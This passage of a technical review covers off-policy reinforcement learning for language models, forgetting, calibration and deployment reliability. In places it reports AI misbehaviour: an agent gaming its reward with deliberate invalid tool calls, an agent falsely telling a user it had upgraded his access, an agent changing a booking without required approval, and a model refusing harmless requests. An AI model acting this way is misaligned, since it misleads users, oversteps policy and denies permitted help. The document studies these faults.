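The sampled data can still lead the policy to settle on an answer that isn't the best. Suppose that a question has three possible answers with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and that the sampler gives them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. The mean reward is 0.58. Training reinforces the second answer with an average weight of 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.58) = 0.132, and the best answer with 0.1 × (1 − 0.58) = 0.042. If training continues on these data, the policy converges to the second answer. Fresh samples from the current policy would correct this, because once the policy mostly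 gave the second answer, the mean would approach 0.8 and only the best answer would still be clearly above it.

The paper concludes that off-policy training needs a limit on how far the policy moves and some control over the data. Its experiments suggest that clipping matters in GRPO mainly because it limits this movement. On GSM8K with old rollouts, GRPO learned almost equally well with and without importance weights as long as clipping stayed on, but it collapsed when clipping was removed. Widening the clipping limits to 0.4 and 3.0 sped up learning and caused instability only when the model never received new data.

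This appears to contradict the Qwen team's run, described earlier, which collapsed as soon as the team removed the importance weight. The Qwen team used an 8-bit sampler and made one update per batch, so its mismatch was mostly numerical, whereas these GSM8K runs used stale data. The weight may be necessary when the mismatch is numerical but not when it comes from stale data.

### OAPL's regression objective

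OAPL, the method of Ritter and colleagues, drops importance weights and clipping altogether. It begins with the same goal as DPO, a high reward with a KL penalty, but measures the penalty from the lagging sampler μ. The best policy then satisfies

β log[π(y) ÷ μ(y)] = r(y) − V

where V is a baseline that OAPL estimates from a group of G rollouts as β log[(1 ÷ G) Σ exp(r ÷ β)]. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides, so learning becomes a regression problem. The best policy is the same whoever wrote the answers, at least if V is exact.

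The gradient shows how this differs from GRPO. Up to a constant, each rollout's gradient gets the weight

A − β log[π(y) ÷ μ(y)], with A = r(y) − V

The second part grows as the policy moves and gradually cancels the first. In practice, Ritter and colleagues use β = 1 to compute V and β = 0.001 in the regression. If one of four rollouts is right, V is 0.36, so the right rollout has an advantage of 0.64 and each wrong one −0.36. If training then makes every token of a wrong 10,000-token rollout 1% less likely, the log ratio is about −100 and the weight shrinks from −0.36 to −0.26. TOPR would multiply the same rollout's contribution by e^−100, which is effectively zero. OAPL can therefore keep learning from long failures until the two parts cancel. A ratio of 5 for the example token changes the weight of its whole rollout by only 0.0016.

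Ritter and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and rollouts of up to 16,384 tokens. OAPL refreshed its sampler only every 50 updates, whereas GRPO with importance sampling used data at most one iteration old. OAPL scored higher on all three benchmarks and avoided the entropy collapse that occurred with GRPO. OAPL training also remained stable with a refresh every 100 updates.

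For programming, Ritter and colleagues trained further off-policy. A 14-billion-parameter model answered every training question eight times, then trained on those answers for one pass, about 400 updates, without refreshing the sampler. The updated model then answered 4,000 questions, and training continued on those answers. On LiveCodeBench, the final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting point, and used about 200,000 rollouts compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. The comparison somewhat favors OAPL, because Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6% and reported the best of their four checkpoints. The sampler was also refreshed only once, so any feedback between sampler and trainer had little chance to build up.

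### Why OAPL may work through hidden pessimism

The derivation of OAPL calls for a single β. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, explain why using two works better. Write ρ for π(y) ÷ μ(y). The regression asks for log ρ = A ÷ β on every answer, but probabilities must add up to one, so the answers cannot all reach their targets unless V is exactly right. The policy that the objective really favours satisfies

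log ρ + τρ = A ÷ β

with τ set so that the probabilities add up (this τ is unrelated to the one in the derivation of GRPO). When τ is zero, ρ is exp(A ÷ β), as the theory intends. When τ is positive, large advantages count for much less. With A ÷ β at 5, the intended policy would make the answer 148 times as likely. At τ = 1 the figure is only 3.7. Sakhi and colleagues call this pessimism, because the policy doesn't commit itself to a few answers that happened to score well. When τ is negative, the policy favours high-scoring answers even more than intended, and small errors in the advantage can change it drastically.

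τ is positive when the average of exp(A ÷ β) over the sampler's answers is above 1. OAPL's baseline, V, makes this average exactly 1 within each group, but V varies from group to group. If each answer's advantage is first averaged over all the groups in which it might appear, the average of exp(A ÷ β) falls below 1, so τ is negative. Computing V with a second, large β makes the baseline roughly the group mean. Advantages then average about zero, and the average of exp(A ÷ β) is above 1. For example, if A ÷ β is +1 and −1 equally often, the average is (2.72 + 0.37) ÷ 2 = 1.54. The second β therefore adds the pessimism that keeps training stable.

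Sakhi and colleagues propose adding a shift of β to the advantage, so that A = reward − group mean + β, with a single β throughout. AsymRE uses the same shift, but Sakhi and colleagues give a reason for its size. When they compared their method with OAPL on Qwen3-8B at lags of 32, 128 and 256 updates, theirs stayed stable and OAPL did not. However, their version of OAPL used the same value in both places where β appears, unlike the version that Ritter and colleagues ran successfully at a lag of 400. The test therefore supports the explanation, but it does not show that the new baseline beats OAPL as its developers use it.

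### Score centering

Score centering acts on the gradient and leaves the weight at 1. Marek and Ryabinin designed it to remove the drift described earlier. In their terms, a token's *score* is s = ∇ log π(token | prefix). They replace it with

s − Σ μ(v) × s(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The sum is the average score of the sampler's tokens, so the centred score always averages zero.

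In the earlier example, where the trainer gave two tokens 50% each and the sampler gave them 60% and 40%, the drift was 0.1. Centering subtracts this drift from the scores, turning +0.5 and −0.5 into +0.4 and −0.6. Their average under the sampler's probabilities is then 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, so when rewards are equal the average update is zero, as it should be. If the sampler and trainer agree, the correction is zero.

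Importance weights also remove drift, but they use a random multiplier that can be huge for rare tokens, whereas the centering term depends only on the prefix. The centering term's main practical problem is storage, because it needs the sampler's probability for every possible token. For 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens, that would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store probabilities for only the 128 most probable tokens and fill in the rest from the trainer. This performed as well as the full version and added less than 1% to training time.

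They tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with a BF16 trainer and three increasingly coarse samplers. The figures are accuracy on the training problems:

| Sampler | No correction | Masked importance sampling | Truncated importance sampling | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| The same, with a 4-bit KV cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | Collapsed late | 51% | 52% |
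| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit KV cache | Under 5% | Under 5% | 12% | 30% |

Every other method in the comparison, including PPO clipping, GSPO and DPPO, also ended below 5% accuracy with the coarsest sampler. Score centering is clearly ahead with that sampler, but a developer would have little reason to use such a poor one. With the middle sampler, truncation does as well as score centering. The accuracy figures come from the coarse sampler's own rollouts, so part of the fall from 58% to 30% may reflect the sampler's arithmetic rather than the trained weights.

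### Correcting the advantage as well

The advantage depends on how the old policy finished the rollout, and neither an importance weight nor a centred score changes it. Suppose the old policy succeeded 30% of the time after a particular first step, the new one would succeed 70% of the time, and the baseline is 50%. An importance weight corrects for how often the new policy would take that step, but the step's average advantage is still negative, so the update makes the step less likely even though it would help the new policy. *COPC* (October 2026) calls this *advantage staleness*.

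COPC, short for Coupled Off-Policy Correction, needs a *critic*, a second network like PPO's that predicts the final reward after each prefix. Let δ_j be the change in this prediction at token j. Ordinary PPO, with the settings used here, adds up the changes from token t to the end. COPC weights the later ones:

A_t = δ_t + Σ clip(r_j) × δ_j, for all j > t

If the old policy later made a mistake that lowered the prediction by 0.4, and the new policy is 80% as likely to make it, the mistake counts as −0.32 against the earlier tokens. COPC uses masking with an upper and a lower limit for the weight w.

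The two corrections interact. Write Δ for the error in the weight and e for the error in the advantage. Apart from the gradient factor, the bias at each token is

Δ × A + r × e + Δ × e

The last term means that the effect of changing one correction depends on the error left by the other. The update also multiplies noise in the advantage by w². The paper therefore predicts that a strict mask should be paired with a weak correction of the advantage, and a loose mask with a strong one. As predicted, in sweeps at staleness 8, 12 and 16, weakening the advantage correction improved accuracy on AIME 2025 when the mask was strict and reduced it when the mask was loose.

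On mathematics with tools, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, COPC averaged 50.3, compared with 48.3 for AReaL's decoupled objective and 43.6 for asynchronous PPO. COPC with the mask but an ordinary advantage scored 48.1, slightly below AReaL, so its whole lead over AReaL came from correcting the advantage. On search tasks with a smaller Llama model, COPC averaged 44.6 and AReaL 41.8, and most of the rival methods collapsed late in training. COPC's final accuracy on AIME 2025 was similar at every staleness from 8 to 64, but the paper shows no other method in that test, so others might also have stayed accurate. A COPC update took 239 seconds, compared with 411 for synchronous PPO. The comparison leaves out critic-free training on fresher data, which would avoid the critic's extra memory.

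### Rankings change with the kind of mismatch

Marek and Ryabinin ran the same set of methods on Qwen3-0.6B with two kinds of mismatch. With an 8-bit integer sampler, score centering did best, alone or combined with importance weights, and the PPO and DAPO clipping rules collapsed. When the sampler had full precision but received new model weights only every 64 updates, neither clipping rule collapsed, and score centering did worse alone than when combined with truncated or masked importance sampling. The combined methods subtract the average of the weighted scores, which also removes the drift that capping the importance ratio reintroduces.

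Score centering needs this correction because it still measures which tokens earn rewards under the old policy. When the mismatch comes from rounding errors, the two policies produce almost the same text, so the correction matters much less.

The opposite result for clipping also has a plausible explanation. Outside its limits, clipping permits only updates that move a token's probability back toward the sampler's. This keeps the policy close to the sampler when the sampler is an old copy of the weights. But if the sampler has a persistent numerical bias and receives new weights after every update, clipping pulls the trainer toward probabilities that keep changing. Marek and Ryabinin say only that clipping suits ratios caused by changes in the policy.

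| Method | Bias | Variance | Conditions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping | Drops tokens that have moved too far, on one side only | High if a bad rollout has a large ratio | Survived refreshes every 64 updates; collapsed with an 8-bit integer sampler (0.6B) |
| Truncated importance sampling | Undercounts tokens above the cap | Limited by the cap | Stable with refreshes every 96 updates (1.5B); weak under the heaviest quantisation (30B) |
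| Masked importance sampling | Ignores tokens outside the range | Limited by the range | Collapsed late with a 4-bit cache (30B) |
| GSPO | Hardly reweights rollouts; drops outliers | Low | Failed under the heaviest quantisation (30B) |
| M2PO | Drops the most extreme tokens | Limited for the batch | Staleness of 1,024, close to fresh GRPO (five models up to 8B) |
| DPPO | Drops tokens whose probability has moved too far | Rare tokens can keep large ratios | Beat GRPO (30B); collapsed with noise in the sampler's weights (0.6B) |
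| OAPL | Holds the policy near the old sampler | No importance weights | Lags of 50 and 100 in mathematics (4B) and about 400 in programming (14B) |
| Score centering | Measures the value of tokens under the sampler | No importance weights | Best under heavy quantisation (30B); needs importance weights on stale data (0.6B) |
| COPC | Limits on both ratios distort weights and advantages | Limited in both | Staleness of 8 to 64 in mathematics (4B) |

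When the sampler is stale but its arithmetic matches the trainer's, the evidence favours methods that limit policy movement or correct the advantage. Removing drift is more important when the sampler is up to date but runs at lower numerical precision. Most large systems have both problems to some degree, so combining score centering with truncation is a sensible choice, although none of these studies tested that combination against OAPL or COPC.

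### What short, amplified tests leave open

Marek and Ryabinin chose severe mismatch because runs of a few GPU-hours rarely showed a difference between the better methods under natural mismatch. They treat a short run with large errors as a stand-in for a long run with small ones. That substitution is reasonable if harm simply accumulates, but it may fail if small errors mostly cancel or if training gradually enlarges the mismatch, as in the full-length runs described earlier.

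Another gap is that the score-centering tests used short rollouts. The method corrects neither changed prefixes nor stale advantages, and both should do more damage in long rollouts. Most tests also used mathematics, where a program can check the answer and nothing outside the text changes. An agent's tools can return different results each time, so the old rollouts may contain situations that the new policy would not meet. If a correction discards rare tokens that matter in other kinds of work, the harm would probably not show up in a mathematics score.

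Even within mathematics, the rankings of these methods are fragile. Pan first found that SAN, a method that does not use sampler probabilities, beat truncated importance sampling in two separate training systems. In one system, a faulty queue had supplied the same batch for the first 33 updates, and all the truncated runs had fallen to zero reward. After Pan fixed the queue, they reached about 0.70, and SAN still led, but by less. In the other system, a script had mistakenly given every truncated run the same data order. After Pan corrected this, the two methods were level, and in a single run at twice the learning rate, truncation led by 84% to 73%.

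## Reliability of the finished model in use

Avoiding collapse during training does not guarantee that a model will work well for its users. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as doing the intended job accurately, consistently and robustly, especially when conditions change. Four measurements make this testable. The *success rate* is the share of attempts that complete a task. *Run-to-run consistency* is how often repeated attempts at the same task end the same way. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and *retention* is how well it keeps its earlier skills while learning new ones.

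Experiments have linked off-policy training to lower success rates and to the loss of earlier skills. Success rates fell sharply in the collapsed runs described earlier because of a mismatch between sampler and trainer, and supervised training on other models' text has erased skills a model already had. No experiment seems to have settled whether off-policy training also harms calibration or consistency, which would require comparing two runs that differ only in how off-policy their data are. Other faults appear even when every rollout is sampled from the current model, or begin only after training has ended.

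No developer would release a collapsed model, so the smaller losses in success rate matter more in practice. Zhu and colleagues' run with ordinary software trailed its exact counterpart only slightly before it collapsed. A developer who stopped training before the collapse could not have noticed the gap without an exact run for comparison.

### Forgetting

Teaching a model a new skill can damage its old ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO on the same prompts. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs each reached between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly flat with GRPO but fell with supervised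 fine-tuning, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

GRPO differs from supervised training in two ways, since it uses the model's own fresh text and also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two on the chemistry task:

| Source of the text | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, fresh | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
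| Stored, from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting | SimPO, a relative of DPO: more forgetting |

The source of the text made the difference, and the wrong answers did not.

Forgetting also increased with how far the model had moved on the new task, measured by the KL divergence Σ π₀ × log(π₀ ÷ π), where π₀ is the model before training. A curve fitted to this measure alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification test and 71% in the language models.

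A small example shows why on-policy training tends to move less. Suppose that a model solves a problem in one correct way 40% of the time and in another correct way 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Keeping only its correct samples leaves a policy that uses the two ways 80% and 20% of the time. The KL divergence of this new policy from the old one is log 2, or 0.69. A teacher who always writes the second solution pulls the model to 100% on that one, at a divergence of log 10, or 2.3. Both policies are always right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own samples gives the closest policy that is always right. (The proof measures KL in the opposite direction from the formula above, but in the image test that direction predicted forgetting almost as well.)

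Forgetting seems to depend on how far training moves the model from the original, rather than on whether the model generated its own training data. In the image test, supervised training on correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study methods that keep sampling from the model but train on slightly old samples, as many large runs do.

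Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, come closer to that case. They first found the same contrast in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their supervised data were correct answers by Llama 3.3 70B. The figures are percentage points gained on the target task and lost, on average, on other tasks:

| Model and target task | Supervised, gained | Supervised, lost | GRPO, gained | GRPO, lost |
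|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty changed little, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with plain REINFORCE usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little, so GRPO's way of computing advantages does not explain the low forgetting either.

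Chen and colleagues then varied the age of the model's own text. Correct answers the model had written once, before training, still caused severe forgetting. Answers it wrote afresh at the start of each epoch (one pass over the questions) caused little or none, and the model still learned the task about as well as from the 70B teacher. This is the nearest thing to direct evidence on staleness. An epoch probably contains more updates than most asynchronous systems allow as lag, so ordinary lag is unlikely to cause much forgetting by itself. The test covered only Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and did not address numerical mismatch.

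The same result is hard to reconcile with the idea that distance from the initial model fully explains forgetting. Filtering the initial model's own answers produces exactly the closest policy in Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, yet training on those answers did cause forgetting. Perhaps several passes over a fixed sample pull a model toward those particular texts rather than toward the distribution they came from. Chen and colleagues also report that KL divergence from the initial model did not always predict forgetting in their experiments.

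Another explanation of forgetting treats old knowledge and the new task as separate peaks in the model's distribution. In a simulation, training on the model's own samples moved the new peak into place and left the old one mostly unchanged, while training on outside samples removed 12% of the overlap with the old peak. When the simulated model started with only one peak, outside samples did slightly less harm than the model's own. Real language models presumably have many peaks, but the simulation cannot show that this is why they forget less when trained on their own samples.

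### Safety data in another model's words

Developers also use outside text to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, a study from February 2026, trained the reasoning model s1.1-7B on three safety datasets whose reasoning came from other sources. They then had s1.1-7B rewrite the examples in its own words and trained it from the same starting point on the rewritten version. The figures are average percentages on four reasoning benchmarks and three safety benchmarks:

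| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Before any safety training, the model scored 57.8 on reasoning and 38.3 on safety. Rewriting therefore recovered much of the lost reasoning performance with little or no reduction in safety. Reasoning accuracy also rose with the share of examples rewritten, from 29.0% when Xie and colleagues rewrote none of the 600 DirectRefusal examples to 66.4% when they rewrote all of them.

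This does not quite prove that unfamiliar wording caused the drop. DirectRefusal uses the same short reasoning pattern before every refusal, and rewriting changes the length and variety of that reasoning as well as its style. Training on a thousand nearly identical short reasoning passages might teach a model to stop reasoning, regardless of who wrote them. Rewriting STAR-1, whose examples contain longer reasoning, gained only 3.4 points, which is consistent with this explanation. Even with the rewritten data, the model lost between 9 and 16 points.

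Full fine-tuning may also be part of the problem. When Xie and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights on rewritten DirectRefusal data, the safety score reached 98.7% and the reasoning score did not fall. Training the same way on the original text barely changed either score.

After training on the original DirectRefusal data, the model also failed in a way that its high safety scores did not show. It refused about half of a set of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, whereas it had refused none of them before this training.

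### Confidence and the most frequent answer

The forgetting studies did not measure calibration, whether confidence means a number the model states or the share of its repeated samples that agree. They provide only a hint about invented facts, through TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods and is one of the benchmarks Shenfeld and colleagues used to track old skills. Recorded solutions could plausibly do harm here, since they can train a student to state things that the teacher had learned and the student has not. This is a conjecture that has yet to be tested against on-policy training with the same questions.

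There is better evidence for a cause of overconfidence that fresh data do not remove. Write q(a) for the share of a model's samples that give answer a, and a* for the right answer. The *Brier score*, a standard measure of how good a probabilistic forecast is, is then

Brier = 2q(a*) − Σ q(a)²

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, rearranges this into

q(a*) = ½ × Brier + ½ × Σ q(a)²

The left side is the chance that a single sample is right, which reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards maximises. The last term, which Fan calls the sharpening term, is half the chance that two samples agree. It grows whenever the model concentrates on one answer, right or wrong.

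Suppose a model cannot tell 100 problems apart. The answer is A for 70 of them and B for the other 30, where a subtle condition applies. If the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, its samples are right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 70% of the time, so training for single-sample accuracy favours always answering A. The mixed policy has the better average Brier score, 0.58 against 0.40 on a scale where higher is better. The model that always answers A looks completely certain but is right on only 70% of the problems, and it will never again produce a correct answer to the other 30 that it could learn from.

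Fan ran 150 updates of GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to see whether real training does this, and sorted the model's errors on MATH-500, using 16 samples per problem. Temperature is a sampling setting, and higher values spread probability more evenly over tokens.

| Source of single-sample errors | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6 | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Loss from taking one sample instead of a majority vote | 16.5% | 11.1% |
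| A correct sample exists, but the majority vote is wrong | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| None of the 16 samples is correct | 16.4% | 16.4% |

All of the improvement is in the first two rows, and a user could also get it by lowering the temperature and taking a majority vote. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 stayed at 83.6%, and on harder contest problems it fell from 56.7% to 53.7%.

Reinforcement learning on a single question should raise the probability of answering it correctly. Fan argues that training on many questions can have a different effect because they share the same weights. On most questions the model's most frequent answer is already correct, so the updates mostly teach it to give its most frequent answer more often. It then does the same on questions where that answer is wrong.

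The growth in the third row is only 1.2 points, or about six problems out of 500, in one small model, so the evidence of no improvement is stronger than the evidence of harm. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained to recognise mock politeness. GRPO raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points when the model always took its most probable token, but the chance of at least one right answer in eight samples rose only from 93.1% to 93.5%.

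GRPO already learns from the model's own samples, so more on-policy data would not help with this problem. Fan proposes changing the objective by training on the Brier term for most of the run and adding the sharpening term back near the end. In simulations, this preserved far more correct minority answers, but simulations are weaker evidence than results from a trained language model.

Another fault in the objective is that it rewards lucky guesses. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that GRPO gives a correct rollout an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only correct one in a group of 16, compared with 1 if half the group is correct. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right answer in 2% of attempts and guesses it in 5% of the rest. About 7% of attempts then succeed, roughly one per group, and 71% of the successes are guesses. The update reinforces these guesses as strongly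 as sound reasoning, even though every rollout comes from the current model.

### The same task twenty times

Users can easily mistake agreement between runs for correctness. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) sampled 16 responses to each of 150 questions from three models. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. In 43% of the cases where it was wrong, at least one of the 16 responses had the right answer, but a user who saw only the majority answer would not have known this.

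For agents, the best data on repeated runs come from a Microsoft benchmark. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 office tasks in retail, hotels, car insurance and staff support, such as changing a booking or granting access to software. A second model played the customer. Afterwards, a program compared the company's database with the intended result, so a polite closing message earned nothing. Each model tried every task 20 times:

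| Model | Success in a single attempt | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate and would behave quite differently in use. On 378 of the 507 tasks, GPT-6 Astra either always succeeded or always failed. Kimi-K3 did so on only 99, so whether it finished a given task was mostly a matter of luck. If someone can check the result and try again, Kimi-K3 solves more tasks. An unattended system would do better with GPT-6 Astra, kept away from the tasks it cannot do. (All of these scores may understate what the models can do, because the agents mostly ran at medium reasoning effort with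 at most 4,096 tokens per response.)

These differences cannot be attributed to off-policy training, because the models also differ in size, data and almost everything else. Comparing the same model before and after training is more informative. *ThinkingBox* (2026), a Microsoft post from November, reports that 50 updates of reinforcement learning on other tasks raised the number of tasks Qwen3.8-27B passed on every attempt from 38 to 107. Li and colleagues report that its single-attempt success rose to 60.8%.

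Sharpening could account for part of that gain, since a task that the model already passed 17 times in 20 needs only a more concentrated policy to reach 20. But sharpening cannot explain one case in the post, in which a traveller asked to swap a $1,450 hotel suite for a cheaper room. Company policy allowed this only with a manager's approval. The original model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, while the trained model left the booking unchanged in all 20. Training reversed the most frequent behaviour in this case, which suggests that GRPO does not always reinforce a wrong majority if other training tasks teach the missing rule.

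That run was synchronous, with the same 24 GPUs alternating between sampling and training. Two asynchronous runs also improved their models, one from 32.9% to 53.2% in single attempts. But they used different models and a learning rate 300 times higher, and trained only a small set of added weights. These runs therefore can't show whether stale rollouts make a model less consistent.

### Shifts that begin after training

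Even a model trained without any mismatch faces new conditions when people start to use it, and importance ratios cannot correct for them.

The requests a model receives change in use, and its success rate can change with them. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of Microsoft's retail tasks but only 8% of its car insurance tasks, although both sets ran in the same sandbox with similar tools. A company that had tested it only on retail tasks would have badly overestimated its performance on car insurance tasks. GPT-5.4 varied much less, completing between 55% and 76% of tasks across the five areas tested.

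In deployment, real users also replace simulated ones. Microsoft's simulated customer follows instructions to stay cooperative, keep to one goal and supply only facts from a script. Real customers misremember things, change their minds and lose patience. Automatic judges also flagged 6.3% of the simulated customer's replies as unsupported or contradictory, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of those flags. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% with one agent to 24% with another, so the simulated customer did not behave quite the same way with every agent.

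Tools return results that the model did not expect. Li and colleagues attribute 80% of failures, averaged over models, to tool errors or fruitless searches from which the agent did not recover. This figure is high partly because their rules assign a failure to this category whenever it applies, even if something else also went wrong. In one case, an employee with read-only access to an internal program asked for permission to make changes. The tool returned an error with the message that he already had access. The agent told him that it had upgraded his access, although nothing had changed.

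A model trained entirely on its own rollouts would also have this weakness if its tools rarely returned such errors during training. The weakness therefore need not come from off-policy data, even though it resembles the compounding errors of imitation.

False statements in the input can do as much harm as the model's own errors. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that models switched from correct answers to wrong ones when the wrong ones were repeated in the text. The models had given their correct answers an average probability of 0.90, and after switching they gave the wrong ones 0.92. A program that sent only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would miss most of these wrong answers.

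The deployed software may differ from both the sampler and the trainer used in training. To save memory, companies often compress a finished model's weights to 8 or 4 bits, which adds rounding errors like those that create differences between the sampler and the trainer. Small updates are at particular risk. In BF16, the possible values for weights between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that many of the changes from reinforcement learning were too small to alter the weights stored at that precision. A 4-bit format is far coarser, so compression could in principle erase some of what the model learned from reinforcement learning while leaving older knowledge intact. Developers can check for this by testing the compressed model, since that is the one people will use.

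Sampling settings can matter as much as training. In Fan's experiment, GRPO raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 38.8% to 51.4% at a temperature of 1.0, but only from 51.5% to 55.7% at 0.6. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 before GRPO therefore improved accuracy about as much as 150 GRPO updates did at 1.0. Length limits can also affect the measured gain. GRPO improved a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 1.0 to 5.5 points, but nearly all of the gain vanished once Fan forced the original model to state an answer when it reached the limit. GRPO had mainly taught the model to finish in time, so a user with a longer limit might see little benefit.

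### Benchmark scores and real work

Benchmarks hold most of these conditions fixed, so two models can tie on them and still perform very differently on real work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the full standard on any task.

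The tasks come from one organisation, so the 17-point gap may not hold elsewhere. The faults Epoch describes are more informative than the gap. In research tasks, models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Measuring calibration on questions with known answers would not reveal this preference, because it concerns the quality of a whole piece of work.

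Differences in off-policy training might contribute to the gap between the two models, but so might almost any other difference in how Anthropic and OpenAI built them. Isolating the effect would require training two versions of one model on the same tasks, with and without the mismatch, and grading both on real work. The exact-agreement systems described earlier make such a test practical for some models. So far, the systems' developers have judged the results mainly on training rewards and mathematics problems.

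### Training on live use

A developer can also address the deployment shift directly by training on what users do. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with the model behind Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Cursor, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting enough user reactions for the next update took one and a half to two hours, which kept the data close to on-policy. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

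The post gives a simple example of a reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making only suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

This setup removes several gaps because the users are real, the requests come from actual work, and the software that serves the model also generates its training data. But each version now determines what the next one can learn. Suppose an early version makes poor suggestions in some programming language and users accept only 10% of them, so training teaches the model to make almost none. Later improvements might have raised acceptance to 40%, but hardly any data would show it because the model now rarely makes suggestions in that language. This is the coverage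 problem again, and fresh data do not solve it because the policy has almost stopped producing the relevant samples. Showing a small random share of the suggestions that the model would otherwise withhold would keep some evidence coming in, but it would annoy some users.

Longer tasks leave more room for error in the reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Cursor, 2026) describes extending the method to Cursor's coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. At first the company discarded attempts that contained invalid tool calls. The agent then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since this avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor changed the rewards to stop both behaviours, which came from optimising the reward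 on almost perfectly on-policy data and not from stale data or rounding.

A deeper weakness of user reactions is that people can reward only what they notice. In Microsoft's benchmark, 81% of failed attempts ended with a clean closing message after at least one change to the records. Other failures involved no change at all. One agent looked up a customer's complaint about a missing parcel and reported its status, but never put the complaint on hold as company policy required. The simulated customer replied, "Thanks, that solves it." Learning from such replies would make the next version of the system fail this way more often.

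A developer with no outside feedback might reward agreement among the model's own answers, and the reward then depends entirely on the model's outputs. *TRUER* (2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 responses share a wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 give other wrong answers. Under GRPO, rewarding the majority answer gives the shared wrong answer an advantage of +0.88 and the right answer −1.13. After the update, the shared wrong answer is likely to win the next vote by a larger margin.

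Checking the stored records, as Microsoft's benchmark does, breaks this loop. But someone has to know in advance what the records should contain, which is possible for a test task and much harder for a new request from a customer.

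## Estimating a failure rate before release

When a developer promises, before release, that a model will fail on fewer than one request in 10,000, the user conversations and scores on record come from the model it will replace. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data from one policy to estimate how well another would perform. The mismatch between policies is the same as in off-policy training, but no later batch will correct the estimate before someone relies on it.

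### Reweighting the old model's answers

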